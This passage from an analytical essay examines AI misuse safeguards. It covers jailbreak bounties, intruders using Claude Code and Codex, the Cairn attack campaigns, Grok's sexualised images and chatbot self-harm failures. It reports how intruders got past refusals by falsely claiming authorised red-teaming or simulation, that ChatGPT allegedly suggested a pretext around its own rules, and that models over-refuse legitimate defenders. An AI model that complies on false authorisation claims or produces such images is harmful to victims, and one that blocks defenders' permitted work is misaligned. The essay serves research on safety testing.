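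If the estimated risk is about to pass the limit, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. To test whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. Risk rose quickly but took three months to pass the limit, because novices needed time to do the work. This result depends on the inputs they chose and assumes that news of the jailbreak prompts no new attempts, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is well publicised.

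The argument now depends on the developer noticing a working method before many people have used it for long, as well as on experts being better than novices. Public methods are the easiest to notice. A secret method may last longer, but it helps fewer people. The hardest case is a method shared by a moderate number of people, such as a private group with a few hundred members, none of whom wants to claim the bounty.

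Anthropic takes much the same approach in its ASL-3 protections. It pays a bounty of between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and the top reward comes to $520 an hour if the search takes 50 hours. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. When someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic uses a language model to write many variations on it, then retrains the classifier on them. In a test on data from the bounty, training on variations of the earlier attacks reduced the success rate of the later ones from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Retraining took less than an hour, but it also increased refusals of legitimate questions, from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent on one set of advanced biology questions.

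However, deploying a new classifier can take days, and Anthropic allows 1 to 10 days for simple repairs and weeks or months for deeper flaws. Clymer and colleagues' daily updates are therefore faster than Anthropic said it could manage in 2025. Anthropic expected an effective public jailbreak to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days, which is 73 days a year at the upper end. The gaps between those days would constantly interrupt someone who needs advice every week, but might not interrupt someone who saved up dozens of questions for a day when a jailbreak was available. Anthropic thinks sustained advice is far more useful than a single session, but accepts that a novice might get a plan quickly and carry it out alone.

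Fable 5 is one example of such a repair. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that one jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls. The model returned on 1 July, about three weeks after its launch, with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Three weeks is within Clymer and colleagues' month, but the 99 per cent figure covers only the already known technique.

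All of this requires the safeguards to be running, which is a separate premise in the safety case. Red-teaming a filter cannot reveal that it is switched off somewhere else. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's biological classifiers had not covered 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026.

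The plan also works only if the harm is slow. Clymer and colleagues admit that a month is too long if a jailbreak lets someone do large-scale damage within a few days. They also think their argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests, and they leave the fast cases as an open problem.

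## Low-skilled intruders using coding agents

Breaking into a company's computers can take less than a day, and security professionals also make most of the same requests. Many intruders now use coding agents, in which a language model writes commands, runs them on a computer and uses the results to choose its next step. Two common ones are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These agents store a log of each session on the machine where they run, and careless intruders have left logs where researchers could read them. The logs show what some unskilled people did, which tests with paid experts can only estimate.

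### More than 1,000 sessions by one intruder

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, describes an intruder who took over a server owned by a friend of the researchers and used it to attack other targets. Before cleaning the machine, the owner copied the intruder's working files. The files included more than 1,000 agent sessions, mostly with Claude Code, and records of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

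The intruder typically gave a vague instruction and left the rest to Claude, which looked for exposed services, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected data. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the researchers concluded that the agent supplied much of the technical ability the intruder appeared to lack. The intruder also made beginner's mistakes, such as asking Claude to edit a CV that included the intruder's full name. The logs contain no evidence that the intruder made any money.

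Across all these sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one. The intruder described the work as an authorised red-team exercise, meaning a test the target had agreed to, and reworded the few requests the models blocked. Most of the blocks came after a break-in, when the intruder asked how to profit from the stolen data. Both models often recognised that a legitimate tester wouldn't need to know this, but the intruder eventually got suggestions.

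For most of this intruder's requests, the safeguards seem to have caused almost none of the delay that Clymer and colleagues' safety case relies on. But the models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were at least a generation old when OALABS published its findings, and the researchers think this may have made them more likely to help. Ten violations in 1,000 sessions is therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would object.

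### Simple claims instead of elaborate jailbreaks

*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes a large collection of prompt logs that Talos, Cisco's security research group, recovered from intruders' computers. The intruders used several companies' models. Most of the time, they simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or tricks. When one intruder's model refused, the intruder switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. In another case, a model began to object only after it had helped build the tools for flooding websites with traffic.

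A criminal group called Aur0ra got an agent to carry out hundreds of malicious operations by falsely claiming they were part of a simulation, according to research by the security company Gambit that Claims Journal (2026) reported in August.

As with the phishers who cropped logos, we can't tell from the logs whether these intruders could have found or copied a better jailbreak if the simple lie had failed. The logs also come from people who kept using the agents, so we can learn little from them about how many others gave up after a refusal.

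### Whether skill still matters

Talos found that an intruder's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices built working malicious projects with limited functions and didn't know how to improve them. Skilled users built what Biasini calls "astonishing capabilities".

Attackers with limited skill can still do a lot of damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes an inexperienced operator in the Talos logs who eventually controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes another, whom Talos took for a novice or intermediate programmer. This operator used AI to turn public information about a known flaw into an automated attack, scanned 9,180 computers and took passwords and source code from 54 of them. The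 success rate was only 0.6 per cent, but automatic scanning let the operator try thousands of computers.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about skill. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Technical skill was one part of the score, and its correlation with the rest was only 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

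Skill only weakly predicts risk. If both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.28 means that 59 per cent of the more skilled half of users would also be in the riskier half, compared with 41 per cent of the less skilled half. The number of different techniques a user asked about was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. The best indicator was whether someone used Claude for lateral movement, which is moving from one hacked computer to others on the same network. The 54 users who did so had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

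Talos judged what people managed to build and do, whereas Anthropic's score measures how worrying a case is. Guru and colleagues say that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. They add its parts instead of multiplying them, so that a case can score highly even if one part is missing. One of their examples is an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an attack program that can spread by itself. This person has no harmful intent and no victim, but the model has still provided a dangerous capability.

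The score also reflects the model's contribution, which may be larger for a novice than for an expert who could have done the work alone. So skill could strongly affect what people achieve yet be only weakly related to the score.

The way researchers find intruders can also hide the effect of skill. Talos saw people who had accidentally exposed their logs. Anthropic saw people it had caught, and then selected accounts with enough detail to classify. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 intruders. In this example, among intruders who do serious harm, researchers find 20 per cent of the skilled, because they hide well, and 75 per cent of the unskilled. Among those who do little harm, researchers find 50 per cent of the skilled and 25 per cent of the unskilled.

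| | All intruders | Of these, do serious harm | Found by researchers | Of these, do serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 200 | 120 (60%) | 64 | 24 (37.5%) |
| Unskilled | 800 | 80 (10%) | 240 | 60 (25%) |

In this example, skilled intruders are six times as likely as unskilled ones to do serious harm, but only one and a half times as likely among the intruders the researchers find. Other patterns of detection could exaggerate the effect of skill instead. Nobody knows which pattern applies to the real cases, so we can't assume the correlation among banned accounts is the same among all intruders.

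Both findings are compatible with AI making unskilled people more capable while experts remain well ahead. Anthropic's figures give some support for the first part. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, and more people of low or moderate skill asked for help inside networks they had already entered. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the rise.

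Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) goes further and says that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It describes a political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each kept up attacks on many victims, work that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show what some individuals can now do but not what most intruders achieve.

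The Talos finding is a reason to keep hiring experts to test against, since experts still do the most advanced work. Anthropic's finding is a reason not to assume that the most skilled person gets the most dangerous help from a model. A test that measures only what experts can do with the model would miss how much it adds to a novice's abilities.

### When a false claim looks like a true one

A company may hire someone to attack its network and report the weaknesses. The tester asks an agent to scan the same kinds of servers and write the same kinds of programs as a criminal would. OALABS Research says the only difference between a legitimate exercise and a ransomware attack is often "who pays for the report", and doubts that even people can reliably tell the two apart.

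There is a limit to what any filter can do if it has only the text of a request. Let P(x) be the share of professionals' requests that consist of text x, Q(x) the same share for intruders, and r(x) the chance that the filter refuses that text. The difference between the two groups' refusal rates can't exceed a measure of how differently they write:

$$\left|\sum_x Q(x)\,r(x)-\sum_x P(x)\,r(x)\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|Q(x)-P(x)\right|.$$

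The right-hand side is 1 if the groups never send the same text and 0 if they send the same texts equally often. If it is 0.1, a filter that refuses 5 per cent of requests from professionals can refuse at most 15 per cent of requests from intruders. A filter that refuses 90 per cent of requests from intruders would have to refuse at least 80 per cent of those from professionals.

Making the model more resistant to elaborate jailbreaks doesn't change this limit, because the OALABS intruder mostly asked for things the model was supposed to give professionals. A model could withstand every attack in a bug bounty like the one for Anthropic's classifiers and still help this intruder.

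Expert red-teamers could also falsely claim to be authorised, so the inequality behind the subsumption claim still holds. But if the model helps a red-teamer who makes this claim, the tester has to decide whether to count that as a failure. Doing so penalises the model for serving professionals, but otherwise the test leaves out the intruder's main method.

Some requests are easier to classify. Few honest testers need to know what a victim's stolen data would sell for, which is probably why the models objected most at that stage. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models now automatically block some activities, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. This can limit the damage from a break-in, but it does not cover the earlier steps, where honest and criminal work look most alike.

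### What broader refusals cost defenders

Making models refuse more often would also hinder defenders. OALABS received several policy-violation notices from Claude while building a tool to read the intruder's logs. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied how often leading models refuse to help with authorised defensive work. They argue that training models to prevent misuse has hidden this failure.

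Saying that the work is authorised doesn't necessarily help an honest user. Scale Labs reports that models seemed more willing to help people respond to harm that had already happened, but that this advantage disappeared when the request claimed authorisation or contained words associated with attacks. In the intruders' logs, by contrast, claiming authorisation often worked. The two results aren't directly comparable, because an intruder can keep rewording a request or changing models until something works. A defender can do this too, but may have to do so while an attack is under way.

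Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* names this problem in its title and recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* points out that a refusal can stop an automated investigation until a person steps in, which gives the intruder more time. It argues that each organisation should set its own limits on the AI it uses for defence. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* adds that some attackers now put material in their malware meant to make a defender's AI refuse to analyse it.

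Cisco and WWT sell security products or services, so they have an interest in defenders getting freer access. But intruders do have alternatives. OALABS thinks the attacks in its logs could be repeated with less restrictive models, and it opposes adding refusals that would affect legitimate red teams. Nick Biasini of Talos had hoped for more protection from the models, but told Axios that the models were "in a tough spot" because they also have to support people who look for weaknesses for a living.

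### Checking the user instead of the request

A company can overcome the limits of text filters by using information from outside the text, such as by checking who the user is. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic now sends riskier requests that could serve either attack or defence through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved defenders continue this work. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. WWT says that both programmes make models less likely to refuse authorised tasks, such as analysing malicious software or checking whether a repair works.

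Verification is easiest for a large security firm, which can apply once for its whole staff. A student, a volunteer who maintains free software, or a small company dealing with its first break-in may struggle to prove that they qualify or may not have time to apply. An approved person can also misuse their access.

Verifying an account also doesn't prove who is using it. The OALABS intruder was using a copy of Claude Code taken from a software developer's server, and had other stolen copies in storage. Anthropic describes a criminal who stole a key to an AI service from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. If verified accounts have fewer restrictions, they become more valuable to steal. Security keys and other strong login checks would help protect them, but a thief who copies a program that is already signed in may never face one.

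Another approach is to watch an account over time. One scan may look innocent, but repeated break-ins at unrelated companies followed by questions about selling their data do not. Suppose that the odds of an account belonging to an intruder start at O₀, and that each session is k times as likely to come from an intruder as from a professional. If the sessions provide independent evidence, the odds after n sessions are

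$$O_n = O_0\,k^n.$$

Suppose the odds that a user is an intruder start at 1 to 1,000, and each session is weak evidence that multiplies them by a k of 1.5. The probability that the user is an intruder is then about 5 per cent after ten sessions and about 77 per cent after twenty. In practice the evidence builds up more slowly, because sessions from the same project tend to resemble each other.

Account-level monitoring can therefore catch people a single-message filter would miss. But a company that banned accounts on reaching 77 per cent would be wrong about nearly one in four of them, and some of those users might be defending a hospital or a bank. If it waits for more evidence, the intruder has more time to work. An intruder who switches stolen accounts every ten sessions never gets past 5 per cent in this example, unless the company can link the accounts. The earlier owner's honest work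 may also make a stolen account look more trustworthy.

Monitoring also exposes sensitive work to the AI company. A professional's sessions may contain a client's passwords and a list of weaknesses the client hasn't yet fixed. Anthropic is adding signals for patterns that single requests don't reveal, such as an agent carrying out many stages of an attack by itself. For example, Guru and colleagues describe a suspected state-backed spying campaign that received the maximum risk score. It used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts did, but an agent linked them and chose the next steps with little human help.

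### Over 1,200 websites at about $4 each

Once an agent can do most of the work, one person can attack very many targets. Cairn is free software that coordinates several AI agents. The operator enters a target and a goal, and the agents record their discoveries on a shared board, which they use to plan their next steps. Cairn's developer says it was not designed for hacking.

*Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), a report from the security company NorForge, describes more than 20 Cairn control panels that likely belonged to criminals and that anyone on the internet could open. Fourteen appeared to belong to one Chinese-speaking group, with more than 1,100 attack projects, mainly against shopping and payment sites. Some other open panels seemed to belong to legitimate testers. To tell them apart, the researcher could look at the targets, language and instructions across whole projects, which provide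 more information than the single request a filter checks.

Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the busiest operator was a single hacker. Starting on 25 September, the hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks and succeeded at more than 100 companies. The instructions were less than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, and the campaign appeared to use both Claude Code and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The AI cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 per successful break-in.

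That comes to about $4 per site, with a success rate of around 8 per cent. If access to one company is worth $1,000, Florêncio and Herley's model of mass attacks implies that sites would have to cut the success rate to 0.4 per cent to make the attacks unprofitable. Halving it would prevent about 50 break-ins but still leave the attacker with a large profit. These figures cover only the cost of the AI, not the operator's time, the servers or the work of selling access.

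The number of break-ins also doesn't measure the harm. Reuters couldn't determine how much data the hacker took. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that the hacker had seen sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site contained only product support information.

It is also unclear whether the operator was unskilled, so the campaign is better evidence that one operator can do a lot with coding agents than that the operator needs little skill. The short instructions show that the agents needed little guidance, but somebody had also set up an automated supply of targets. Leaving the control panels open was careless, and Snorre assumes that state-backed groups would know how to secure theirs.

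*Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports a smaller case that came to light in November, in which Chinese-speaking attackers using Cairn gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations. Their success rate was much higher than in the larger campaign, but there were far fewer break-ins.

### Ordinary security against AI agents

Organisations can also protect themselves, whatever the AI companies do. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the attacks the agency had seen since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency's conclusion that the attackers had exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The agents worked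 faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that later tools might be quieter.

Good security practice works here much as a security key does against phishing. If a company fixes a flaw or takes an unnecessary service off the internet, nobody can use it to get in, whether they are an expert, a novice with an agent or an operator attacking a thousand sites. This works without the company having to identify the attacker or check whether a claim of authorisation is true.

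Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns* describes an early case in which a Russian-speaking attacker used AI to help break into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker relied on control pages that were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords. Basic measures, either requiring a second login check or closing those pages to outsiders, would have blocked that route.

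Even some of the more impressive attacks depended on an avoidable opening. In one of the Cairn break-ins, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems and found a control panel on the public internet. After hours of trial and error, they exploited a subtle flaw in it. Snorre told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond an amateur using ready-made tools. But if the panel had been reachable only from inside the company, the agents couldn't have attacked it directly, even if the company didn't know about the flaw.

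The agency's conclusion covers the attacks it had seen by November and depends on organisations following the advice. A forgotten service might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can now find it in minutes. Companies that are slow to fix weaknesses therefore lose much of the protection they used to get from attackers' limited time.

The attackers may also get better models. On 1 December, the NCSC published a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, even though it contained no deliberately planted flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours. Exposing less also helps against undiscovered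 flaws, which updates can't repair.

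## Harm from users who needed no sophisticated attack

The intruders who used coding agents had to claim that they had permission, but many of the people who used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of strangers in January 2026 only had to ask. In conversations about self-harm, a chatbot can also fail someone who isn't trying to get past its safeguards.

### What people asked Grok to do

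Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that from late December users flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in real photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Some of the women were actresses or influencers, and others appeared to be ordinary users. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Between then and 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

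There are three estimates of how many of the images were sexualised. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted those that Grok's account posted over 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Conger and colleagues at the New York Times ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images were sexualised, according to results reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group then applied that proportion to a total of about 4.6 million images.

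| Estimate by | Period | What it counted | Total | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed | about 160,000 | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 1.8 million | about 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 3.0 million | about 11,400 |

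The highest figure depends partly on how the campaign group defined a sexualized image. It counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's picture of himself would probably have been counted. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group did not look at the prompts or the original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented, so the three million figure is not a count of victims.

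The estimate for children is less certain. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000 made over 11 days. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could add to the error. Even if the estimate were far too high, there would still have been thousands of these images.

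### A paywall and a ban on bikinis

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation to users who paid for certain features. Conger and colleagues say that this significantly reduced the number of images. A tester who checked only whether a determined attacker could still get an image would have rated the change as worthless, because anyone could subscribe. It helped because most of the harm came from people who made little effort, and a small fee put many of them off. It did not protect people whose harassers were willing to pay.

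The following week, X said that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The rule also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

The problem continued after both changes. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had found explicit material still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok produced sexualised images even when users said outright that the people shown had not consented. A filter that looked for signs of bad intent would easily have caught those requests.

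Regulators opened cases quickly but have been slow to finish them. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, began investigating X on 12 January and can fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X*. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, says the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. By then Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding, and it expected to publish an update before the end of the year.

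The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still undecided in early December, when a separate EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect.

### What xAI had tested

On 30 December 2025, the day before the surge, xAI (2025) updated its policy for managing serious risks, which covers malicious use and loss of control. xAI measured dangerous knowledge with three tests of biology, chemistry and related subjects and one test of hacking. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. In the policy, xAI promises continual work against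 jailbreaks but does not mention sexual images of real people.

It focuses mainly on catastrophes, which it defines, following a California law, as incidents that contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. The August version (xAI, 2025) had set the threshold for deaths at 100. Image abuse falls below either threshold, however many people it harms, because each image is a separate incident.

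xAI had also tested for less extreme crimes. For its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), it wrote thousands of requests with clear criminal intent, in six languages, and tried them with and without jailbreaks. Grok 4 answered at most 1 per cent. xAI also instructed the model to refuse requests involving child sexual exploitation, and used separate filters to screen for child abuse material and self-harm. But the card reports no test of image editing. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, describes the refusal test as a set of single requests and lists the same filters.

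These results look excellent and may well be accurate for the text requests xAI tried, but they don't measure what happens when someone uploads a photograph. A related text model did worse in an outside test that covered a broader list of harms. Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning* calls that model less safe than the others Microsoft evaluated for the same service, with higher risks of harmful content, including sexual content, and of successful jailbreaks.

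The company that made Grok had not listed the harm, and X, which published the images, left a second gap in its own risk reports. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok. In one, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as low risk because it judged its controls to be adequate. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system.

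### Long conversations about self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it over several months. According to the complaint, ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from turning to his family, and suggested a pretext that would let it answer questions it would otherwise refuse. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody stepped in. In an amended complaint, they accuse OpenAI of loosening its rules on self-harm before his death.

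OpenAI denies that it caused the death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, it said that ChatGPT had urged the user to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts long before he started using ChatGPT. It also said that he had broken its terms of use, which require parental consent for under-18s and forbid users from bypassing safeguards. Both sides' accounts are claims made in a lawsuit, not court findings.

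In *Helping people when they need it most*, a blog post published the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its own rules. The post describes a general weakness and doesn't establish what happened in the Raine case.

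A long conversation would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened, because small risks add up over many replies just as they do over many attacks. If one reply in 1,000 is seriously wrong, and the errors are independent, a test of ten replies has only about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. The chance of at least one such error in 1,000 replies is 63 per cent. A person who talks to a chatbot every day for months can receive 1,000 replies without ever trying to get around its safeguards.

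In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users a week, that is 1.2 million people. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1 per cent of them, that would affect 12,000 people a week. The estimate relies on software to find these rare conversations, and OpenAI warned that small changes in measurement could change the numbers considerably.

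Two studies from 2025 suggest why an ordinary refusal test could miss this. McBain, Cantor and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how risky each question would be to answer. None of the three directly answered any question in the highest risk category, but they did not reliably distinguish between the middle risk levels. In *For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!*, Schoene and Canca held multi-turn conversations with six chatbots, first stating an intention to self-harm and then giving a harmless-sounding reason for asking. The chatbots often then gave detailed harmful information, even though the stated intention was still in the conversation.

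McBain and colleagues' test would have given a developer good reason to trust a model's answers to the most dangerous questions when each is asked on its own. Schoene and Canca's test shows that this protection can disappear within a few messages. Their method is a jailbreak, but it needed no technical skill, and a person in distress could do something similar by accident.

### Simulating a person in distress

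Researchers have since built tests around unwell users rather than attackers. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues wrote 16 conversations in which a user's delusions grow over 12 messages and lead towards some harm. The user stated dangerous plans openly in some conversations and only hinted at them in others. The researchers ran every conversation on eight models, which gave 1,536 replies. They scored whether each reply confirmed the delusion, helped with the harmful request, or suggested getting help.

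The models suggested help in only about a third of the replies where it was called for, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never did. When the user only hinted at the danger, the models confirmed more delusions, assisted more often with harmful requests and suggested help less often. Models that tended to confirm delusions also tended to assist with harmful requests, so a developer might catch the second problem early by testing for the first.

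The scripts were fixed, so the simulated user's next message was the same whatever the model replied. A real person might calm down after a good answer or grow more attached after a flattering one. VERA-MH, a test that the mental health company Spring Health introduced in 2025, uses one language model to play a user at a chosen level of suicide risk and another to grade the conversation. The grader checks whether the chatbot notices the risk, asks about it, and steers the person towards human help. In a later study, its grades agreed with those of clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. This agreement supports the grading but doesn't show how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

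OpenAI has also started to test its models in long conversations. In October 2025, it said that its newest model gave the desired response in 91 per cent of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. It reported reliability above 95 per cent on a separate set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI designed and graded these tests itself, and even a long test conversation is much shorter than months of daily use.

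Measurements on real users are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1*, a safety report on the next model, found no change on self-harm for one version and an improvement for the other, both with low statistical confidence. It also reports that one version may have got worse on another measure. Jailbreaks are covered in a separate section, with their own test. A model can therefore improve on jailbreaks while getting worse on these measures, and a developer who looked only at jailbreaks wouldn't notice.

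### Does a missing test count against the claim?

Someone defending the subsumption claim can reply that neither case contradicts it. The claim concerns a defence that stops the strongest attacker, and there is no sign that Grok had such a defence against undressing people. If users with no skill got these images by asking, an expert could have got them too, so the loss was close to total on both sides of the inequality. The fault was that nobody reported running a worst-case test on this harm, which would have found the problem on its first request.

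For images of adults, the problem may have started earlier, with what xAI wanted the product to do. X announced its rule against pictures of real people in revealing clothing only in the middle of January, so before then a red team had no such rule to test against. Vergnolle writes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, and cites a press report that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The article is an opinion piece that relies partly on allegations, but its account fits the sequence of events. The harm was also foreseeable, as *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok would remove women's clothes in images, publicly on X.

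The reply is that these users were out of scope because the developer had someone else in mind. Under its framework, xAI identifies the "critical steps" where a bad actor building a weapon would get stuck, and puts safeguards there. This makes sense for a long and difficult project, but it overlooks people who want to humiliate an acquaintance, because they can do that without such a project. xAI seems to have kept this focus after the scandal. In the framework it adopted in June, xAI (2026) says it focuses particularly on malicious use and on ways around its safeguards, and its four main risks are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation.

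The rejoinder is only partly convincing as an account of Grok. The framework sorts harms mainly by how many people could die, and a threshold of 50 deaths would exclude these images even if only experts could make them. xAI had also already considered crimes that take no skill, since its filters covered child abuse material months earlier. The later *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, issued under the company's new name, SpaceXAI, has sections on child safety and self-harm as well as jailbreaks, so a developer can add such harms without giving up worst-case tests. It still needs those tests. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* also cites a January report on a Telegram channel whose members kept finding new jailbreaks for Grok, and simple refusals would not have stopped them.

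The reply is stronger for self-harm. OpenAI had this harm in scope and had trained its models to respond to it. But a test built around an attacker checks whether the model gives a forbidden answer, and a person in distress can come to harm without one. The model might agree that nobody else understands them, or fail to mention help. This case resembles the airport attacker who wants the less valuable target, except that the person in distress may not want to harm anyone else and may not think of the conversation as an attack. Hobbyist jailbreakers can't stand in for these users either, because they enjoy beating the safeguard and stop once they have.

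OpenAI's defence in court shows how hard it is to fit such a user into a threat model. The company says Adam Raine got round ChatGPT's safeguards. If so, a teenager without special skills defeated them, and an expert could have done the same. His parents allege that ChatGPT led him round them, in which case he wasn't an attacker in the ordinary sense. The inequality holds on either account, but a test limited to skilled attackers seeking forbidden answers would have covered only the company's version.

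An expert can talk for months, hint instead of asking, and report every reply that might hurt someone vulnerable, so a worst-case test that included all this would cover the distressed user. But the tester would have to know about that user first to decide how long to talk and what to count as a failure. The claim therefore doesn't help testers find new harms, though its defenders can keep it true by widening the test after each one.

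A jailbreak test can also lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. Suppose one chatbot ends the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide, and another keeps talking, refuses to discuss methods and encourages the person to call somebody. An attacker who wants forbidden information will probably get less from the first, so it will score better on the test. But a suicidal user who has told nobody else may be much safer with the second.

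## Choosing which attackers to test against

The choice of test attackers can decide which defence a company installs. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several ways to describe attackers. Most rank attackers by what they can do, and leave out what they want and how many there are.

### A single ladder of strength

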